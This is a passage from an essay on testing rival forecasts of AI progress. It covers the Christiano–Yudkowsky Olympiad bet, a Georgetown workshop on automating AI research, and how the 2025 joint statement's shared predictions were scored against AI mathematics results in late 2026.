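The fourth observation has come closest to happening. Cotra had imagined a "crystal ball" that showed how AI companies use their own systems, and METR's assessment of Anthropic provided an imperfect view of this kind. It found faster research, but not the broad deference to AI that Cotra described. In October 2026 Narayanan was still arguing that AI is a normal technology on The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026). That is consistent with what he said in 2025, since none of the five observations has clearly happened. But three of them lack a threshold, so nobody could show that he should have changed his mind.

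Narayanan left the thresholds open because he would rather test whole worldviews than narrow questions, which he thinks forecasters concentrate on because they have clear answers. In his proposal, each side lists many indicators, researchers gather the data, and people judge which worldview fits the data better. He is right that no single yes-or-no question captures the claim that the outside world limits the speed of AI. But the judges will have worldviews too, so the two sides would need to choose the judges and the grading rules before the data arrive.

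Cotra also noticed that she and Narayanan were asking about different parts of the economy. Narayanan asks when AI will have changed nearly everything, which depends on the slowest adopters, such as hospitals and courts. Cotra is concerned with where the first explosive consequence will appear, and that depends on the fastest and perhaps least lawful users. Average AI adoption across the economy could rise slowly for years, as Narayanan expects, even if the event Cotra fears were close.

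Her questions also led Narayanan to concede that a pause in AI development could be warranted. That concession is hard to find in his essays, and someone who reads only those might think he opposes a pause under any circumstances. She asked him to suppose that a randomised trial had found AI could talk ordinary high school students through making smallpox. He said he would rather control the necessary materials than pause development. When she pressed him, he said he could see "some version of a pause being warranted" if the evidence was compelling and freely available models weren't as good as the best ones.

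### A bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

In late 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Paul Christiano argued at length about whether powerful AI would arrive gradually or suddenly. Both thought it could be catastrophic. Christiano expected AI to transform the economy fairly smoothly, in a way people could see coming, while Yudkowsky expected life to continue much as usual until a sharp break.

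The discussions produced one clear disagreement, over whether an AI would be able to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano gave this less than an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) wrote that an AI gold would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a very sudden takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%.

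These figures also imply what he should have concluded if no AI had won. If x is his probability of transformative AI by 2040 without a gold medal, his overall 25% has to equal the weighted average of the two cases:

0.25 = 0.08 × 0.40 + 0.92 × x

This gives x = 23.7%. By the same calculation, the result he thought likely would have lowered his probability of a sudden takeoff only slightly, from 30% to 28.3%.

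Christiano also worked out how much credit the winner would deserve. If an AI won gold, the likelihood ratio would be 16 to 8, or 2 to 1 in Yudkowsky's favour, which he called one bit of "epistemic credit". If none did, it would be 92 to 84, or about 1.1 to 1 in his own favour. He first suggested that people who trusted the two men equally should give Yudkowsky twice the weight after an AI gold. A reader objected that this was far too much for a question neither man had studied closely, and Christiano largely agreed.

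AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, and Christiano confirmed that he had lost the bet. The result is weak evidence about the original argument, as he had warned in 2022, when he wrote that the bet mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. There was almost no trend to extrapolate, and companies had invested little in proving theorems, so neither man's general theory of AI progress implied much about the outcome. When the bet resolved, one commenter had lost track of which models of the world had led to the disagreement.

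The wording could also have caused a dispute. Yudkowsky had once spoken of the technical capability existing "by the end of 2025", but Christiano meant an AI built before that summer's Olympiad. Christiano had to explain the difference on the page of the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. If the first system that was good enough had appeared in October 2025, both could have claimed to have won.

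Christiano also wanted Yudkowsky to risk being wrong by naming events that he thought very unlikely and Christiano did not. They found none that would resolve "before the end of days". Yudkowsky did name events that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling within four years before any catastrophe, or a company spending $10 trillion to train one model. Neither was likely to happen soon, and if Yudkowsky was right about the sharp break, there might be nobody alive to settle a bet. Christiano thought that worldviews don't usually "get falsified so much as modestly undermined".

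A question's value depends on which forecasters are using it and what they want to settle, and the same event was much better evidence between other forecasters. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had given an AI winning gold a 2.3% chance and Yudkowsky had given it 16%, so the likelihood ratio between their forecasts was about 7.

### The Georgetown workshop

In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University held a closed workshop on the automation of AI research. Attendees included Kapoor, Thomas Larsen of the "AI 2027" team, and staff from AI companies, government and universities. Helen Toner, who helped organise it, had already seen people disagree over METR's chart of the length of task AI can complete. *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI* (Toner, 2025) describes two reactions to the chart. Some people extend the curve and expect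 AI to do month-long tasks by 2030. Others point out that the chart uses a 50% success rate and isolated software problems, so we may learn very little from it.

AI has since moved well ahead of that curve. At the current pace, it would go from week-long to month-long tasks in seven or eight months, around the middle of 2027. Yet anyone who made the second group's objections in 2025 can still make them about the new figures.

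Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, report that workshop participants easily talked past one another because they pictured automation differently.

| Picture of automation | What happens as AI does more of the research | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | Each gain speeds up the next, so remaining obstacles soon fall | People drop out and AI becomes far more capable than them |
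| Fizzle | AI does more and more, but its research yields too little to sustain the gains | Capabilities level off fairly early |
| Amdahl's law | AI cannot do some of the tasks, and these set the pace | Progress stays manageable and people stay closely involved |
| Expanding pie | Progress keeps requiring new kinds of work that only people can do | Progress may be very fast, but people remain central |

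Toner and colleagues adapted their drawings of the last two from Kapoor. The fourth is the most interesting because it separates two claims that the public debate usually combines, that research will become many times faster and that people will no longer be indispensable to it.

All four pictures predict that AI will do a growing share of today's research tasks, so data on that share cannot settle which is right. Participants could also explain away each other's examples. Someone who expects slow progress might cite AI's struggles with a mouse and keyboard as a sign of limited intelligence. Someone who expects fast progress can answer that the software around the model is poor and performance will jump once developers fix it. When the second person points to the rising share of automated tasks, the first can answer that those tasks were the easiest to specify and check.

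The participants also disagreed about what would follow if AI did automate AI research. Some found it obvious that such a system would be good at most other things. Others expected that developers would have to collect data and adapt the system for each new field, at great cost. Toner and colleagues trace this disagreement to different assumptions about sample efficiency (how little data a system needs to learn a new task) and serial experimentation (the need in many fields to see the result of one trial before planning the next).

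Testing these assumptions would give better evidence than another count of automated tasks. Researchers could measure whether sample efficiency improves as AI does more research, how well skills learned in simulations carry over to real work, and how much automated laboratories speed up experiments. To distinguish an explosion from an expanding pie, they could record whether human researchers keep taking on new kinds of hard-to-automate work or have less to do.

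Toner and colleagues still conclude that it may be hard to detect or rule out an intelligence explosion in advance. They rank research skills in four levels, from lowest to highest: engineering, running experiments, having ideas and setting strategy. They knew of no benchmarks for the top two, and data on those may appear only shortly before AI can do everything. They suggest measuring how quickly AI moves through the lower levels, but that helps only if the higher levels are not a different kind of problem, and the sceptics believe they are.

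### Why shared expectations cannot settle the dispute

Participants at the workshop, including Kapoor, Larsen and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. This was encouraging for cooperation, but it made the next few years less likely to show who was right.

Suppose one side gives an event an 80% chance and the other gives it 75%. If it happens, the likelihood ratio is 80 divided by 75, or about 1.07, so a reader who started at even odds would end 51.6% confident in the first side. If ten independent events of this kind all happen, the combined ratio is still only about 1.9. If one side gives an event a 60% chance and the other gives it 10%, the ratio is 6 if that single event happens.

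Even the ratio of 1.9 is optimistic, because it requires all ten events to happen and the first side expects only about eight. Each event that doesn't happen favours the second side by 25 to 20, so eight successes and two failures bring the overall ratio back to 1.07. If the first side's probabilities are correct, about a hundred such questions would provide as much evidence, on average, as one question with forecasts of 60% and 10%.

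Forecasters can therefore publish many accurate predictions without giving anyone a reason to prefer their worldview, if the other side would have made the same predictions. Such a record can still show that the forecasters are careful.

### What the two teams signed

The failed search led to the joint statement that Asterisk published in November 2025. Carlini wrote the first draft from conversations with the others, and the two teams then edited it until it represented their views.

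Much of the agreement depended on their definition of strong AGI, which they summed up as "humans in the cloud". Such a system would by definition be better than people at switching to new tasks when AI took over the old ones, so the usual reason to expect new jobs would no longer apply. This made it easy for Narayanan and Kapoor to agree that strong AGI within a decade would not be normal technology. In exchange, Kokotajlo's team agreed that AI will be a normal technology before strong AGI, although a footnote adds that it might stop being normal somewhat earlier. The disagreement then shifted to whether anyone can build such a system soon.

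The policy agreements have more substance. All the signatories think nobody has solved alignment and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They oppose giving today's AI autonomous control of critical systems, such as data centres, nuclear weapons or government decisions. They want independent audits of AI systems during and after training, legal protection for outside researchers who test them, and enough expertise in government to follow the industry. They think AI's spread through the economy is generally good. They also agree that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous, though only one team expects an explosion.

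The two teams still disagree about superhuman AI. Kokotajlo's team considers alignment essential for it, and allows that people might one day hand important decisions to AI systems that have been rigorously shown to be safe. But both teams want AI companies to reveal more about their progress, which would help settle the dispute and make AI safer.

### Scoring the shared forecasts

| Shared expectation in November 2025 | Date | Position in December 2026 |
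|---|---|---|
| AI could match experts on the main existing benchmarks, perhaps even ARC-AGI-3 | 2027 or 2028 | Ahead of schedule on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the test setup |
| AI might still fail to book a flight reliably | End of 2029 | Too early to score |
| AI will speed up AI research, but not dramatically | Until strong AGI | Disputed |
| AI won't be able to work alone for long periods | Until strong AGI | Doubtful |
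| Strong AGI will probably not arrive | Before 2029 | Still standing, but one team now has doubts |
| AI will not be able to discover new science independently | Early 2029 | Already wrong for mathematics, on most readings |

ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test made up of unfamiliar interactive environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the best AI models scored below 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize's results in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard setup.

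The signatories had specified that a single system should be able to do this without special tuning for each task. An adapted setup is not quite the same as special tuning, so they could reasonably argue either way about whether AI has saturated the test. AI at least came close, more than a year before the end of their window. But they described saturation only as "possible" by 2027 or 2028, and nothing could have proved that wrong. Nothing could have disproved the expectation about flights either.

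The forecast about research speed fails because it gives no number. Readers could disagree about whether METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has nearly doubled is dramatic or modest. The forecast about working alone also gives no number, but it looks weaker. Anthropic reports in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* that in September 2026, dozens of AI agents under one researcher wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. One person cannot have directed each of those agents closely.

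### The mathematics of autumn 2026

The clearest miss is about science. Early in September, AI produced a computer-checked solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems. On 6 October, OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms that multiply whole numbers in very slightly fewer than n log n steps, where n is the length of the numbers. Many experts had believed this was impossible. Scott Aaronson describes the breakthrough in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026).

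On 26 October, OpenAI released an AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. That result is half of another Millennium Prize problem. Five outside experts accepted the proof in November. They also complained that OpenAI had not properly credited the human work behind it, according to *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (November 2026), by Douglas, Gross and colleagues.

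A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed within weeks. Williams thinks it might be the most important advance in mathematics in a century. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, credits the proof to Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checked version from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

Whether these results refute the joint forecast depends on what "independently" and "science" mean. Alpoge took part in proving the Riemann hypothesis, so that result alone would not refute the forecast. The October results are harder to dismiss, because AI generated the algorithms and the Yang–Mills proof. People still chose the problems, but nobody denies that mathematicians make independent discoveries when they solve famous old problems, which they did not choose either.

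A defender could also say that mathematics isn't a science, since it needs no experiments. That exception would have been sensible, but the signatories didn't make it. AI has not yet shown that it can choose a research question, run the experiments and establish a new fact about the physical world on its own. In Epoch AI's test, models could not even reinvent a good training method for AI. The fairest verdict is that the forecast failed in mathematics more than two years before its deadline and is still open for the experimental sciences.

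### What a shared miss can show

If both teams had given these discoveries the same low probability, the likelihood ratio would be 1, so the miss would favour neither team. It would still be a reason to trust both teams' short-term forecasts less. Both teams had seen the same models and benchmark results, so they could easily make the same mistake, even though people often treat a forecast as especially safe when opponents share it.

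But their probabilities were probably not equal. Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2030, and strong AGI would by definition be able to make discoveries. His probability of AI making them by early 2029 must therefore have been at least as high as his probability of strong AGI by then, which can't have been tiny. Suppose it was 35% and Narayanan and Kapoor's was 10%. The discoveries would then favour his team by 3.5 to 1, even though both teams had signed the same sentence. Nobody can calculate the actual ratio, because the signatories recorded only their shared expectation, not their individual probabilities.

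The miss supports the superintelligence camp's general expectation that AI's abilities will grow fast, but it doesn't show that AI can run a company or that a powerful system will transform the economy in a year. It also does little to weaken the economic half of the normal technology view, because that half doesn't depend on slow technical progress.

Narayanan could also point to the distinction he drew in the Bankless debate between tasks like chess, where computing power limits people, and tasks like writing. Proving theorems is somewhat like chess, because a computer can check every step. He made this distinction a year before the discoveries, so he didn't invent it to explain them. But he and Kapoor did not use it to predict that AI would soon solve famous mathematical problems, so they can't claim the results as a success.

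The forecast about strong AGI shows how quickly common ground can disappear. In 2025, Kokotajlo's team agreed "only barely" that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Two days of searching in 2025 did not find a disagreement, but there may be one now. Narayanan and Kapoor have published no figure. If we assume 5% for them and take 50% for Lifland and colleagues, the likelihood ratio would be 10 to 1 in favour of Lifland and colleagues if AI reaches that level in time, and about 2 to 1 in favour of Narayanan and Kapoor otherwise.

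### What a useful indicator needs

The signatories wrote in the Asterisk statement that they were working together on measures that could distinguish the two futures before either arrives. Toner and colleagues published 14 candidate measures, grouped into general abilities, benchmarks for research skills, and signs of automation inside AI companies. Their most valuable and most feasible candidates include the length of tasks AI can complete, the pace of progress in AI research, and researchers' own impressions.

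They chose these to track the automation of AI research, which does not always show which camp is right. To find that out, the two camps must expect clearly different results, agree beforehand on how to measure them, and get an answer early enough to act on it. The answer should also be hard for the losing side to explain away.

| Indicator | Do the camps expect different results? | Is there an agreed measure? | When would it give an answer? | Likely excuse |
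|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on existing benchmarks | Rarely | Yes | Within months | The test does not reflect real work |
| Pace of progress inside AI companies | Yes | Partly | Within months | Higher scores are not better science |
| Whom AI companies hire and dismiss | Yes | Yes, if companies disclose it | Possibly too late | Companies had other reasons |
| Number of examples AI needs to learn an unfamiliar job | Yes | Not yet | Perhaps within a year or two | The AI had already trained on similar work |
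| Large-scale replacement of workers | Yes | Not yet | 2030 | A recession or new laws interfered |

Benchmarks are good tests in every respect except the ones that matter most here. Hiring data look more promising, but Toner and colleagues note that companies might stop relying on their researchers before they stop employing them, in which case the data would lag behind the actual change.

The fourth indicator is the best candidate because it tests the assumption behind Narayanan's speed limit. Cotra suggested in their conversation that enough practice on video games might let an AI learn to be a lawyer from 10,000 real examples instead of 10 million. A commenter on the joint statement asked Narayanan and Kapoor more sharply whether they thought it extremely unlikely that AI would learn complicated travel booking from 10 examples instead of 10,000. The speed limit will hold if AI needs thousands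 of real cases for every new job, because developers will have to collect them in workplaces, but much of it will disappear if ten are enough.

To run such a test, researchers could wait until a model had finished training and then invent a company with its own products, rules and awkward customers. They would give the model 10, 100 or 1,000 examples of employees' work and have experienced managers grade its performance without knowing how many examples it had been given. Cotra pointed out that outsiders rarely know whether a model is learning something new or had already learned it in training, and inventing the company would help with this problem. The invented office would still be simpler than a real one, so the researchers would also have to repeat the test in a few willing businesses.

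Before any results come in, each camp should state a probability for every outcome and what it would believe if that outcome occurred, as Christiano did for the Olympiad. Narayanan and Kapoor observe in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that contradictory worldviews can each seem tautological to the people who hold them. So without advance statements, both sides will find it easy to believe they had expected the result all along.
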